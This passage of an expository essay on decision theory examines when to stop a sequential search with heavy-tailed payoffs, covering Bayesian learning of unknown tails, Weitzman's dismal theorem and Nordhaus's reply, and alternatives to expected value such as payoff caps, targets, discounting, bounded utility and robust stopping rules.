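Other philosophers think a rational person can stick to a plan without being forced to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) traces this idea of resolute choice to Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. The standard test case is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can earn $10,000 by moving up one setting, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, yet the highest ones are agony.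 Bratman argues that the self-torturer should choose a setting in advance and stop there, because if he keeps revising the plan he will end up regretting it.

Regret gives the searcher much less guidance than it gives the self-torturer, who eventually reaches a setting at which he wishes he had stopped earlier. With recall and α below 1, the searcher may have bad stretches, but their position improves without limit in the long run. They need not ever form a lasting wish that they had stopped earlier, even though never stopping gets them nothing.

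Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that a plan is needed. Someone who surfs the web before writing a memo has to stop in time to finish it, but one more second never makes the difference. On their view, it is enough to stop at some acceptable point, even though one more second would be slightly better. This fits the search well, since any stopping point avoids the disaster. But the memo's deadline rules out very late stopping points, and the unlimited search has no deadline. Neither this view nor resolute choice gives the searcher a reason to stop at a million instead of a thousand.

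### Accepting that no option is best

There may be no reason to stop at any particular point. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God lets somebody choose any finite lifespan, and longer is always better. They think the question of which lifespan to choose has no answer. One can only rank the choices: two years is better than one, and three is better still. If the value of a longer life levels off towards a ceiling, choosing a very large number of years comes close to the best possible. If its value grows without limit, one can't even recommend a very large number without picking some arbitrary level as large enough.

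Pollock came to think that this situation is normal. *Against Optimality* describes an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is better than delivering it to the second. But delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better than just delivering it to the first, and adding a recharge to the first plan makes that plan better again. Almost any plan loses to a longer one in this way, so Pollock concludes that an optimal plan is not well defined outside toy problems. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock 2005) therefore treats decision-making as a process that never ends and has no precise target.

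The robot's difficulty is milder than the searcher's. Its plans keep improving because Pollock adds unrelated goals to them, and one can still compare the two deliveries with everything else held fixed. That doesn't help in the search, where the better rules all pursue the same goal. Accepting that no rule is best does remove the contradiction, because if every rule has a better one, the existence of a better one can't by itself make a choice irrational. But it leaves the searcher with very little advice. Never stopping is still wrong, but a searcher who stops at 5 has made only the same kind of mistake as one who stops at 5 billion.

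### Denying that the problem can arise

Another response is that money, or whatever the searcher finds, has limited value. Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 proposed that each extra coin is worth less to somebody who already has many. Bernoulli measured the value of wealth by its logarithm, and the logarithm of a Pareto draw has a mean of 1/α, which is finite for every α. But Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes can restore the infinite expectation if utility has no upper limit. Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational person's utility must be bounded.

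Arntzenius and colleagues argue against bounding utility with the example of Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, and they require unbounded utility. Even with bounded utility, the unlimited search would have no best rule. Every target is reachable, so a higher target has a higher expected utility as long as more is always at least slightly better. But a bound makes the lack of a best rule much less troubling, because a high enough target brings expected utility as close to the bound as the searcher likes.

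One can also deny that anyone ever faces such a search. Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game a liar, because no bank could cover every prize. Data can't easily refute this kind of objection. For example, a fitted tail index of 0.8 for the intensity of wars implies an infinite mean only if the power law continues past the point where a war would kill everyone. But Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the evidence supports a probability distribution for the value of humanity's future that has no defined expectation.

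A searcher who doubts that infinite-mean sources exist can still face an infinite expectation. Hájek and Michael Smithson point out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the St. Petersburg paradox reports, that any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so even a slight chance that the offer is genuine gives it infinite expected value. Doubt does, however, remove the certainty of reaching any target. Suppose that a source has a 99.9% probability of being normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and is otherwise Pareto with α = 1. One more draw then has an infinite expected value whatever the searcher already holds. But a searcher who insists on netting 10,000 will almost certainly succeed only if the source is Pareto, and will otherwise search forever.

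## Unknown distributions: how uncertainty about the tail changes when to stop

So far, the searcher has known the distribution of the draws, but real searchers usually have to learn it as they go. Each draw may be worth keeping, and it also changes what the searcher expects from later draws. Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, credits Michael Rothschild's 1974 work with showing how this learning changes a sequential search. Morris DeGroot had already studied the special case of normal draws with an unknown mean in 1968.

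### The predictive distribution

Suppose the searcher has several candidate distributions in mind and starts by giving each one a probability. These starting probabilities are the prior. After every draw, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the candidates under which that draw was likely and lowers the probability of the others. What matters for the next decision is the predictive distribution, the distribution of the next draw after averaging over the candidates:

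P(next draw > x) = the sum, over all candidates, of (probability of the candidate) × (its chance of exceeding x)

The expected gain from one more draw is also an average over the candidate distributions. A single candidate with an infinite mean therefore makes it infinite, as with the earlier source that was 99.9% likely to be normal.

The predictive probability of a very large payoff is a sum over the candidate distributions, each weighted by its probability of being the true one. Far out in the tail, the candidate with the heaviest tail dominates this sum. A Pareto candidate with a probability of 1% contributes 1% of its own chance of exceeding a million, while a thin-tailed candidate contributes almost nothing. The predictive tail is as heavy as the heaviest candidate's when there are finitely many candidates, but it can be heavier than all of them when the candidates form a continuous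 range.

### Normal draws with unknown mean and variance

Suppose the draws are normal, but the searcher knows neither the mean nor the variance. A common prior for somebody with no information treats every value of the mean, and every value of the logarithm of the standard deviation, as equally plausible. After n draws with average x̄ and sample standard deviation s, the next draw is then predicted by

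x̄ + s√(1 + 1/n) × T,

where T has a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution looks like a normal one in the middle, but it has a power-law tail with index n − 1. Every candidate is thin-tailed and the prediction is heavy-tailed, because a small sample can't rule out a variance much larger than the one it shows.

After two draws, the tail index is 1. If the draws were 10 and 12, the searcher gives the next one about a 1 in 1,800 chance of exceeding 1,000, and a 1 in 1.8 million chance of exceeding a million. A normal distribution fitted to the same two draws would put 1,000 about 700 standard deviations above the mean. Whatever the first two draws were, the expected gain from a third is infinite, so a searcher who maximizes expected value will pay any finite cost for it.

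This infinity disappears with the third draw, when the index rises to 2 and the predictive mean becomes finite. What remains is an odd relationship between the size of a find and the case for going on. Let d be the distance of the best find above the average of the three draws, and let q = s√(4/3). The expected gain from a fourth draw works out to

½ (√(2q² + d²) − d).

The table applies this to a searcher whose first two draws were 0 and 1.

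| Third draw | Best find held | Expected gain from a fourth draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 200 | 49 |

With a known distribution, a better find always reduces the expected gain from another draw. Here the expected gain from a fourth draw is a hundred times as large after a third draw of 200 as after a third draw of 2, because 200 is strong evidence that the draws vary far more than the first two suggested. A very low third draw also raises the expected gain, since it too suggests a large variance and the searcher can still fall back on the 1. If a draw costs 0.5, the expected gain from the fourth draw alone exceeds its cost whenever the third was above 2.22 or below −1.16, so the searcher can only want to stop if the third draw fell between those two values.

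Baucells and Zorc (2025), in *Search in the Dark*, solved this problem for searches with recall, using a family of priors that keeps the calculations manageable. They describe it as a longstanding open problem. The set of offers at which the searcher should stop may be empty, especially early on, or it may consist of one or two bounded intervals. With two intervals, from the lowest offers to the highest, the searcher should continue, stop, continue, stop and continue again, so no single reservation value can describe the rule.

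When the payoff distribution is unknown, the searcher can standardize the best find by measuring how many estimated standard deviations it lies above the estimated mean, and can express the cost of a draw in estimated standard deviations too. Baucells and Zorc show that it is optimal to stop exactly when the standardized find exceeds a threshold that depends on the standardized cost, and they give an algorithm for computing that threshold.

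The standardized form shows more clearly why enormous offers fall outside the stopping region. With the noninformative prior, the best of n draws is at most (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations above their average, which is 1.15 for three draws and 2.85 for ten. As the best draw grows, its standardized value approaches that limit. But the estimated standard deviation also grows, so the standardized cost falls towards zero and the threshold rises.

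The effect weakens as draws accumulate. If all the earlier draws were close to zero and the latest is a huge value M, the expected gain from one more is about 24% of M after three draws, but only 0.25% after ten. If each draw costs 1, the tenth would have to be about 400 for this effect to justify an eleventh. A value that large would make most people doubt that the draws came from a normal distribution.

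Uncertainty about the mean alone doesn't have this effect. In Ma's model, a person scrolls through search results of unknown overall quality, and the best policy is to stop once the best find is far enough above the estimated quality of the page. An excellent result raises the best find by more than it raises that estimate, so it is still a reason to stop.

### Good finds, bad finds and censored observations

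*Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (Lehrer and Li, 2026) divides the change in expected gain after each draw into two parts. The fallback-value effect is never positive, because a better find in hand leaves less room for improvement. The learning effect can be positive or negative, depending on whether the draw makes the searcher more or less optimistic. If the learning effect can outweigh the fallback-value effect, continuing may be right even when the next draw isn't worth its cost by itself, because the searcher may learn from it that the source is richer than it seemed.

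One of their examples has payoffs from 1 to 4 and two candidate distributions. The poor one yields a 1 in 90% of draws, while the rich one yields a 2 in 60% and a 4 in 26%. A searcher who holds a 1 and is 90% sure that the distribution is poor expects to gain 0.30 from another draw. If that draw is a 2, the probability that the distribution is poor drops to 37.5%, because a 2 is fifteen times as likely under the rich one. The expected gain from drawing again rises to 0.38, even though the searcher now holds a higher payoff. If each draw costs 0.35, the expected gain is below the cost before the searcher finds the 2 and above it afterward.

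Lehrer and Li then consider a searcher who has less information. In their main model, the searcher learns the exact value of a draw only if it beats the best find so far, and otherwise learns only that it fell short. A firm testing new versions of a product may be in this position if it carefully measures only the versions that beat the current one.

A second example, again with payoffs from 1 to 4, shows the effect. The poor source yields each value with a probability of 25%. The rich one yields them with probabilities of 20%, 10%, 30% and 40%. A searcher who holds 3 and thinks the sources equally likely has an expected gain of 0.325 from one more draw. Drawing another 3 and seeing its exact value raises this to 0.332, since a 3 is more common under the rich source. If the searcher learns only that the draw was no better than 3, the expected gain falls to 0.317, because the poor source produces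 such draws 75% of the time and the rich one only 60%.

Censoring thus removes one way a draw can raise hopes without improving the find in hand, but a breakthrough can still raise them. Lehrer and Li derive the exact condition under which the better fallback always outweighs the new optimism. They assume two candidate distributions that cross only once, with the poor source giving higher probability to every value up to some point and the rich source to every value above it. When the condition holds, the expected gain never rises, and the simple rule of stopping once the next draw isn't worth its cost is optimal again. If the searcher sees every value, the corresponding condition is extremely restrictive. The first example shows why the single crossing matters. Its two distributions cross more than once, and the draw of 2 that raised the searcher's hopes was a breakthrough, which censoring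 would not have hidden.

Censoring doesn't make the searcher better off, because someone who sees every value can always ignore some of them. The extra information can only help, though using it requires a more complicated rule. Censoring also doesn't make an infinite expected gain finite. It reduces how much the searcher's beliefs change after each draw, but the average change over all possible results of the next draw is zero with or without censoring.

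### Pareto draws with an unknown tail index

For normal draws, the expected gain became finite after the third observation, but if the draws come from a Pareto distribution with an unknown tail index, it may stay infinite no matter how many are observed.

The usual prior for α is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to α^(a−1) e^(−bα), with a mean of a/b. It is convenient because the logarithm of a Pareto draw is exponential with rate α, which makes updating very simple. After n draws, a becomes a + n, and b grows by the sum of the logarithms of the draws. The chance of exceeding x for a given α is x^(−α). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives the predictive chance of exceeding x:

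(b / (b + ln x))^a

This falls like a power of ln x, which is slower than any power of x, so the predictive mean is infinite for every a and b. More data changes only a and b, so the mean stays infinite however much data arrives.

Suppose the searcher starts with a = b = 1 and then makes 100 draws that fit α = 3 perfectly, so that their logarithms add up to 33.3. The updated distribution for α has a mean of 2.94 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Compared with a source known to have α = 3, the predictive chance of exceeding 1,000 is nine times as high, and the chance of exceeding a million is about 1,500 times as high, though both are still minute. The probability that α is 1 or less is only about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, but this makes the expected gain infinite. A searcher who ranks options by expected value would therefore never stop, just as with a source known to have an infinite mean. If α were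 known to be 3, the reservation value at c = 0.01 would be 7.

An upper limit on payoffs makes the predictive mean finite, and in this case almost any limit will do. If every payoff above a million counts as a million, the mean is about 1.5, and raising the limit to 10⁷⁵ makes no noticeable difference. Only payoffs of around 10⁸⁰ and above push the mean up, and no real search offers payoffs that large.

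With fewer draws, the limit on payoffs matters a great deal. Suppose the same searcher has made only five draws, and α = 1.5 fits them best. The probability that α is 1 or less is now 27%. The predictive mean is about 10 if payoffs are capped at a thousand, about 300 if they are capped at a million, and about 36,000 if they are capped at a billion. If α were known to be 1.5, the mean would be 3.

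### Excluding the heaviest tails by assumption

The searcher can also keep the predictive mean finite by ruling out values of α below some floor above 1. The mean of a Pareto draw is α/(α − 1), so the predictive mean is then at most 3 for a floor of 1.5 and 11 for a floor of 1.1. Requiring only that α be above 1 isn't enough, because α/(α − 1) grows so quickly as α approaches 1 that its average is still infinite unless the prior puts little weight near 1.

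The next table shows how much the floor matters after the same five draws, at c = 0.01. The right-hand column gives the value already in hand at which the next draw is worth exactly its cost to a searcher with these beliefs.

| Lowest α the searcher allows | Holding at which the next draw just pays |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1,200 |
| 1.25 | 940,000 |
| 1.1 | about 300 trillion |
| No floor | None |

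The five draws barely help to choose between these rows, since they are 80% as likely under α = 1.1 as under the best-fitting value of 1.5. A thousand draws might settle that choice, but no finite sample can justify having a floor at all. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each α by the likelihood of the draws, which is positive for every α whatever the sample. Data can therefore make the probability that α is below 1 as small as one likes but never zero, and the infinity remains unless that probability is zero.

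The Dirichlet model makes the role of the prior even plainer. It treats the prior as a number A of imaginary earlier draws, and the predictive distribution is a weighted average of the prior distribution and the values actually seen. Nothing seen so far lies above the best find m, so after n draws the expected gain is

A/(A + n) × (the expected gain over m under the prior distribution).

In this model, a good find is never a reason to keep searching, and Lehrer and Li list the model among the cases where the simple cutoff rule still applies. But everything the searcher believes about payoffs above m comes from the prior. If the prior distribution has a finite mean, the expected gain shrinks with every draw and the search ends, but if the mean is infinite, the expected gain stays infinite however many disappointing draws the searcher makes.

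A searcher who doesn't want to rely on such an assumption can use a rule that needs no prior, but must then pursue a goal other than maximizing expected net payoff.

### The dismal theorem

Economists have argued over the same mathematics when studying catastrophic losses. They often measure the utility of consumption C by C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is the degree of risk aversion. When γ is above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. John Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that the existence of expected utility under this assumption is "fragile". Expected utility is finite if the logarithm of consumption is normal with a known mean and variance, but if people have to learn the mean and variance from data, their predictive distribution for the logarithm is a Student t and expected utility is minus infinity. This is because the loss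 of utility grows exponentially as log consumption falls, while the probability of such low consumption shrinks only like a power.

The Pareto search has the same structure for gains. The payoff grows exponentially with its logarithm, while the predictive probability of a large logarithm again shrinks only as a power, so the searcher's expected gain stays infinite after any number of draws. The same is true when the logarithms of the payoffs are normal with an unknown mean and variance.

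Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, generalized Geweke's example from the normal distribution to a wide class of distributions with an unknown scale, and called the result the dismal theorem. If future consumption has no lower limit, people today would give up an infinite amount for one extra guaranteed unit of consumption in about two centuries, however many observations they have. Weitzman therefore added a lower limit and tied it to the value people place on the survival of civilization. As that value rises, the limit falls towards zero and the amount people would give up grows without bound. If γ is 2 and survival is worth 100 times annual consumption per head, the limit is 1% of present consumption. If survival is worth 1,000 times annual consumption per head, the limit is 0.1%.

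William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) explains that heavy tails alone are not enough to make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. If the tail of economic disasters follows a Pareto distribution with exponent k, that value is infinite only when γ is at least k + 1. Similarly, in the search problem, a heavy tail leaves the expected gain finite as long as α is above 1.

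Nordhaus estimated k from ten-year falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, k was 4.2, so the theorem would apply only if γ exceeded 5, well above the 2 that Weitzman uses. For falls of more than 70%, k was only 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. That tail still isn't heavy enough for the theorem to apply at γ = 2, but the evidence is weakest for the largest falls, which matter most.

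Nordhaus also argues that science can sometimes supply the missing limit. Weitzman's main example of an uncertain scale was the warming caused by a given rise in carbon dioxide. Nordhaus uses a 400,000-year ice-core record to derive an upper bound of roughly 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, which rules out an infinite expected loss from that source. Searchers may have similar knowledge. A company looking for a new drug can put some limit on what the world would pay for it, even if it can't infer that limit from its trials so far.

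In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman grants that it is easy to remove the infinity with a limit or a different prior, but he objects that the answer then depends heavily on the details of how one does so. The two economists agree on more than this exchange suggests. In a passage quoted by the blog The Old Canard (2014), Nordhaus concedes that the evidence on how probable extremes are may "speak softly or not at all".

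An infinite expected gain from drawing again directly affects the searcher's decision, because that gain is already the difference between drawing again and stopping. One of Nordhaus's points therefore doesn't carry over to search. He notes that an infinite expected loss is relevant to a decision only if some policy changes it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, for example, their probability wouldn't affect how much to spend on the others.

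Nordhaus also proposes checking whether the best policy settles down as one includes rarer and rarer events. In the Pareto example with 100 draws that fit α = 3, raising the cap on payoffs from a million to 10⁷⁵ leaves the predictive mean at 1.5, so any sensible cap will do. In the example with five draws that fit α = 1.5, every thousandfold increase in the cap multiplies the mean at least thirtyfold. Weitzman's objection applies in full to the searcher in this second example, who can't decide when to stop without first deciding how large a payoff could be.

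## Criteria that can replace expected value

A searcher can pursue a goal other than maximizing expected net payoff. Three Pareto sources with a cost of c = 0.02 per draw are convenient for testing the alternatives. The reservation value is 50 at α = 2, but there is none at α = 1 or α = 0.5 because the mean is infinite. A good replacement for expected value would give a sensible answer in all three cases without relying mainly on a number that the searcher has to make up.

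### Capping payoffs

The simplest change is to count every find above some level B as worth exactly B. The expected gain over a holding v is then the area under the tail x^(−α) between v and B. Setting it equal to c gives:

- α = 2: V* = 1/(c + 1/B)
- α = 1: V* = B·e^(−c)
- α = 0.5: V* = (√B − c/2)²

| Cap B | V* at α = 2 | V* at α = 1 | V* at α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 47.6 | 980 | 999.4 |
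| 1 million | 50.0 | 980,000 | 999,980 |
| 1 billion | 50.0 | 980 million | 999,999,368 |

At α = 2, the cap hardly matters once B is far above 50, because it lowers the expected gain by only 1/B, which is small compared with the fee. At α = 1, each doubling of the cap adds 0.69 to the expected gain, about 35 times the fee, so the searcher always continues until a find is within 2% of the cap. At α = 0.5, the threshold is even closer to the cap.

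Overestimating the cap can therefore do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a searcher at α = 1 assumes a cap of a million, but the source can't yield more than 900,000. No draw reaches the threshold of 980,000, so the search never ends. A searcher who assumes a cap of 100,000 when the true cap is a million settles for too little, but stops after about 98,000 draws on average.

### Budgets and targets

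A searcher can also fix the number of draws in advance and take the best find, or fix a target and take the first find that reaches it. The second rule is known as satisficing, a term Herbert Simon introduced. Both rules are well defined whatever the tail of the payoff distribution.

| | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median best find in 1,000 draws (cost 20) | 38 | 1,443 | 2.1 million |
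| Median best find in 2,000 draws (cost 40) | 54 | 2,886 | 8.3 million |
| Average number of draws to find 10,000 or more | 100 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| Average cost of finding 10,000 or more | 2 million | 200 | 2 |

In the table, doubling the budget from 20 to 40 adds 16 to the typical best find at α = 2, which is less than the extra 20 spent. It adds 1,443 at α = 1 and more than 6 million at α = 0.5, and in both cases every later doubling also adds more than it costs. A budget therefore limits the search but is not itself a reason to stop there. In practice, the reason usually comes from outside the search, because the searcher has limited money or other uses for it.

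A target works better when it reflects a real need. Somebody who needs 10,000 for an operation, and has no use for more, should search if the operation is worth more to them than the average cost of finding the money, which is 200 at α = 1. This calculation depends on the chance that a draw exceeds 10,000 but not on how far it exceeds it, so the infinite mean doesn't affect the result. The searcher still has to know that chance, because the average cost of reaching the target rises from 2 at α = 0.5 to 2 million at α = 2. Adding a budget limits how much the searcher can lose by misjudging it. With a budget of 1,000 draws, the chance of finding 10,000 is nearly 100% at α = 0.5, 9.5% at α = 1 and 0.001% at α = 2.

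Targets also help when one person pays another to search. In *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search*, Durandard, Vaidya and Xu study an employer who knows only one of the projects that the searcher could explore and judges each contract by its worst case. Every contract that is optimal in this sense pays the searcher only if the prize exceeds some minimum, because otherwise the searcher might stop too early.

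### The median and other quantiles

The median of a payoff exists even when its mean doesn't, which makes it an obvious candidate. For a searcher who makes n draws and keeps the best, the median net payoff is about

(n/0.693)^(1/α) − cn.

At α = 2 this peaks at 18, after about 900 draws. At α = 1 it rises by 1.42 with every extra draw, and at α = 0.5 it rises by more each time, so neither has a best number of draws. A more cautious searcher could use the result that 99.9% of searches exceed, but at α = 1 that also rises with every draw, by about 0.12.

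Even at α = 2, the median is a poor guide once the searcher can react to what they find. The threshold rule with V* = 50 has a median of 41, compared with 18 for a fixed number of draws. A searcher can raise the median further by aiming for a net payoff of 70 and giving up after 120,000 draws. Slightly more than half of these searches succeed, so the median is 70, but the rest typically lose about 2,000. The median doesn't depend on how bad the worse half of the results are, so a searcher who maximizes it will accept any loss in that half to raise it.

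### Discounting later payoffs

Delay can also count against continuing. Suppose each draw takes time, and everything received or paid one draw later is worth 0.1% less. By continuing, the searcher now loses part of the value of the find in hand, and loses more when the find is larger. At α = 2, the threshold falls from 50 to 23.

With discounting, a search at α = 1 is no longer certain to reach a given target. A find at draw n must exceed T/0.999ⁿ to be worth T today, and this threshold grows exponentially. The probabilities of exceeding it at each draw have a finite sum whenever the logarithm of X (counted as zero when negative) has a finite mean, as it does for every Pareto source. The chance of ever finding something worth 10,000 today is 9.5%, and for a million it is 0.1%. The fees for an endless search now total only 20 in today's money, so searching forever is no longer ruinous.

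Even with discounting, the expected payoff is infinite, because 99.9% of an infinite mean is infinite. Discounting therefore needs a cap as well, and at α = 1 the two together work much better than a cap alone. Raising the cap from a million to a billion only raises the threshold from about 5,200 to about 11,400, because a searcher who holds 10,000 loses 10 for every draw they wait. At α = 0.5, however, the same increase raises the threshold from 536,000 to 49 million.

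### Logarithmic and bounded utility

Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility makes the test search easy if each draw costs a fixed amount of utility, k. The logarithm of a Pareto draw is exponential with mean 1/α, and the threshold becomes

v = (1/(αk))^(1/α).

A cost of k = 0.02 in log units means that each draw reduces the value of the eventual find by about 2%. The stopping threshold is then 5 at α = 2, 50 at α = 1 and 10,000 at α = 0.5, and the search takes an average of 25, 50 and 100 draws, respectively.

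The assumption about costs is essential. If the searcher pays in money and can borrow without limit, they can still reach any target with certainty, and the logarithm of the target has no upper limit. The calculation for a single draw leads to the same conclusion. At α = 1, another draw that costs less than 1 raises the expected logarithm of the searcher's total wealth however much they already have, because a fixed fee matters less as they get richer.

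Where costs do scale with the find, logarithmic utility also helps a searcher who doesn't know the tail index α. With the gamma prior for α, the expected gain in log utility is finite from the first draw onward, although the expected gain in money never is. After 100 draws that fit α = 3, the next draw is just worth its cost to a searcher holding 2.7, compared with 2.6 if α were known to be 3. After five draws that fit α = 1.5, this break-even value is 131, compared with 10 if α were known to be 1.5. Uncertainty about the tail still raises the break-even value a lot after so few draws, but the value stays finite, and the searcher needs neither a cap nor a floor on α.

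However, Menger's objection to unbounded utility still applies, because even the expected logarithm is infinite when a source's payoff exceeds x with probability 1/ln x. The gamma prior with a = b = 1 implies nearly this distribution before any data arrive.

Only a bounded utility function keeps expected utility finite for every tail, and its bound then plays the role of the cap. For example, let a find of x be worth sx/(x + s), which is close to x for small finds and approaches s for large ones. With a fee of 0.02 in the same units, the threshold at α = 1 is 4.35 times s. The searcher still has to choose s, and the threshold is proportional to it.

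### Ignoring small probabilities

The searcher can ignore large payoffs that are very improbable instead of limiting their value. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010) surveys the long history of this idea, including the use of "morally impossible" for sufficiently improbable events. A run of twenty tails has a chance of about one in a million, and longer runs hardly ever occur in simulations of the St. Petersburg game. Monton (2019) defends a modern version in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Maximizing expected utility can, with high probability, leave people needlessly poor and close to death, so Monton would treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake.

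Applied literally, the advice to ignore improbable outcomes would make a searcher ignore every possible value of a Pareto draw, because each exact value has probability zero. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) avoid this problem by considering the probability of getting a given payoff or a better one. If that probability is below a threshold ε, the payoff counts only to break ties. They treat extremely bad payoffs in the same way.

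For a single draw, this works much like a cap at ε^(−1/α). With ε at one in a million, the cap is 1,000 at α = 2, which gives a threshold of about 48; a million at α = 1, which gives about 980,000; and a trillion at α = 0.5, which gives about a trillion. Because the cap rises as the tail gets heavier, it offers only weak protection against heavy tails, where the searcher needs it most.

An event with a negligible chance in one draw can be likely over many, so a rule that ignores small chances gives different answers depending on how draws are grouped. Suppose each draw costs 1 and has a one-in-ten-million chance of yielding a prize of a billion. A searcher who decides one draw at a time, and ignores chances below one in a million, never starts. If the same searcher treats ten million draws as a single project, the chance of success is 63%, and they will spend up to 10 million on it. The Pareto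 search with α = 1 has the same ambiguity, since deciding draw by draw gives a threshold of 980,000 and deciding in blocks of a thousand gives 980 million.

If probabilities are assessed over the whole search, a rule that ignores improbable payoffs has no effect at α = 1 when the search has no limit, because the search eventually reaches every target. For the rule to apply, the searcher first has to limit the number of draws, and the result then depends mostly on that limit.

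In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) lists related problems with excluding improbable states. Which states an agent excludes can depend on how someone describes the world. If the agent excludes the states concerned, they become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. They will also refuse any bet on an excluded state, even at excellent odds.

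### Guaranteeing a share of the best possible payoff

In *Robust Sequential Search*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020) ask what a searcher can achieve without assigning probabilities to the possible distributions. The searcher pays no fee, but each draw multiplies the eventual payoff by a discount factor δ below 1. The searcher can go back to earlier draws and starts with some positive payoff in hand. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk evaluate a rule by the ratio of its expected payoff to the best expected payoff achievable by someone who knew the distribution. They look for the rule that makes this ratio as high as possible in the worst case, across all distributions and at every point in the search.

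Maximizing the worst-case payoff itself would be useless here, because the source may yield nothing and the safest course is never to search. A rule without randomness also cannot beat not searching. The searcher may miss a very large payoff if the rule is to stop at once, or wait forever if it is to continue until something better turns up. The usual Bayesian rules almost never randomize, so they have the same weakness.

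When payoffs have no upper limit, the best such rule that depends only on the current best find is surprisingly simple. After every draw, whatever the searcher holds, they stop with probability

q = (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

This rule guarantees a quarter of the best achievable payoff. The derivation starts from the worst case, an enormous prize with a tiny chance of appearing on each draw. The quantity 1 − δ can be read as the chance that outside events end the search in a given round and leave the searcher with nothing. Let κ be the chance that the searcher stops voluntarily before this happens. The searcher keeps the prize only if they have not stopped before it appears, which contributes a factor of 1 − κ, and then stop before outside events end the search, which contributes a factor of κ. The product κ(1 − κ) is largest at κ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, and solving κ = 1/2 for q gives the formula.

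At δ = 0.999, the searcher stops after each draw with probability 1/1,001. For a Pareto source with α = 2 and no fee, this yields about 18 on average, which is 56% of the best threshold rule's average of about 32 and much better than the guarantee. If the source can produce only one value better than the starting payoff, a similar rule that stops as soon as that value appears guarantees half.

Knowing an upper limit on payoffs can greatly improve the guarantee. It rises to at least half if the searcher starts with at least 1/89 of the maximum, and to two thirds if the searcher starts with a sixth of the maximum. The chance of stopping then increases with the value of the best find so far.

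Under this criterion, the searcher needs no prior but also learns nothing from the draws. In a 2016 draft, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk show that this lack of learning follows from the criterion, because no finite series of draws rules out any distribution that might matter for the worst case. A searcher who has made ten thousand worthless draws is therefore as likely to continue as one who has just begun, although most people would want to use that evidence.

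The guarantee also doesn't extend to the two hardest test cases. It requires a finite mean, because at α = 1 the best achievable payoff is infinite and a quarter of it is not a useful benchmark. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk leave open how to search when each draw costs a fixed fee, and whether a rule that uses the full history could guarantee more than a quarter when payoffs are unbounded.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue more generally that people who avoid options merely because their probabilities are unknown are open to a money pump, a series of trades in which they give up for no gain something they could have kept for free. This counts against considering only the worst-case payoff. It is less clear whether it also counts against guaranteeing a share of the best payoff, since that criterion can favour searching an unknown source over taking a certain payoff.

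### Timid and reckless preferences

Each of these criteria implies a position in a wider dispute about tiny probabilities of enormous value. Beckstead and Thomas introduce the dispute with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on for 50,000 trades. Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. The table shows how many trades people with different goals would accept.

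| What the person maximizes | Trades accepted | Chance that the ticket works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected years | 50,000 | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |
| Expected years, ignoring chances below one in a million | About 13,800 | About 1 in a million |
| Expected logarithm of (1 + years) | About 1,000 | 37% |
| Median years | 692 | Just over 50% |
| Expected years, counting at most 10 billion | 10 | 99% |

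Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, meaning that for any sure payoff and any positive probability, getting some larger payoff with that probability is better than getting the sure one. It may be timid, meaning that sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Or it may be intransitive, meaning that A is better than B and B better than C, but A is not better than C.

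Maximizing a capped payoff or a median is timid. Logarithmic utility is still reckless, although it leads to stopping early in this example. Under logarithmic utility, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a long enough life is better than a certain 100 years, but that life would have to last about 10²⁰⁰⁴ years. The distinction between logarithmic and bounded utility therefore probably matters less in most practical searches than one would expect from the labels "reckless" and "timid".

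Beckstead and Thomas find timidity hard to accept when the payoff is something like lives saved. If the value of happy lives has an upper limit, then how much it matters to help people here depends on how many happy lives there are in remote galaxies. Bounded utility can also favour long shots. In their example, the people of a near-perfect society have good records of an equally good past but can't quite rule out that the records are fake. If the past was good, the world is already close to the maximum value and further benefits count for almost nothing. So a policy that helps a few people only if the records are fake may be better than one that helps everybody only if they are genuine.

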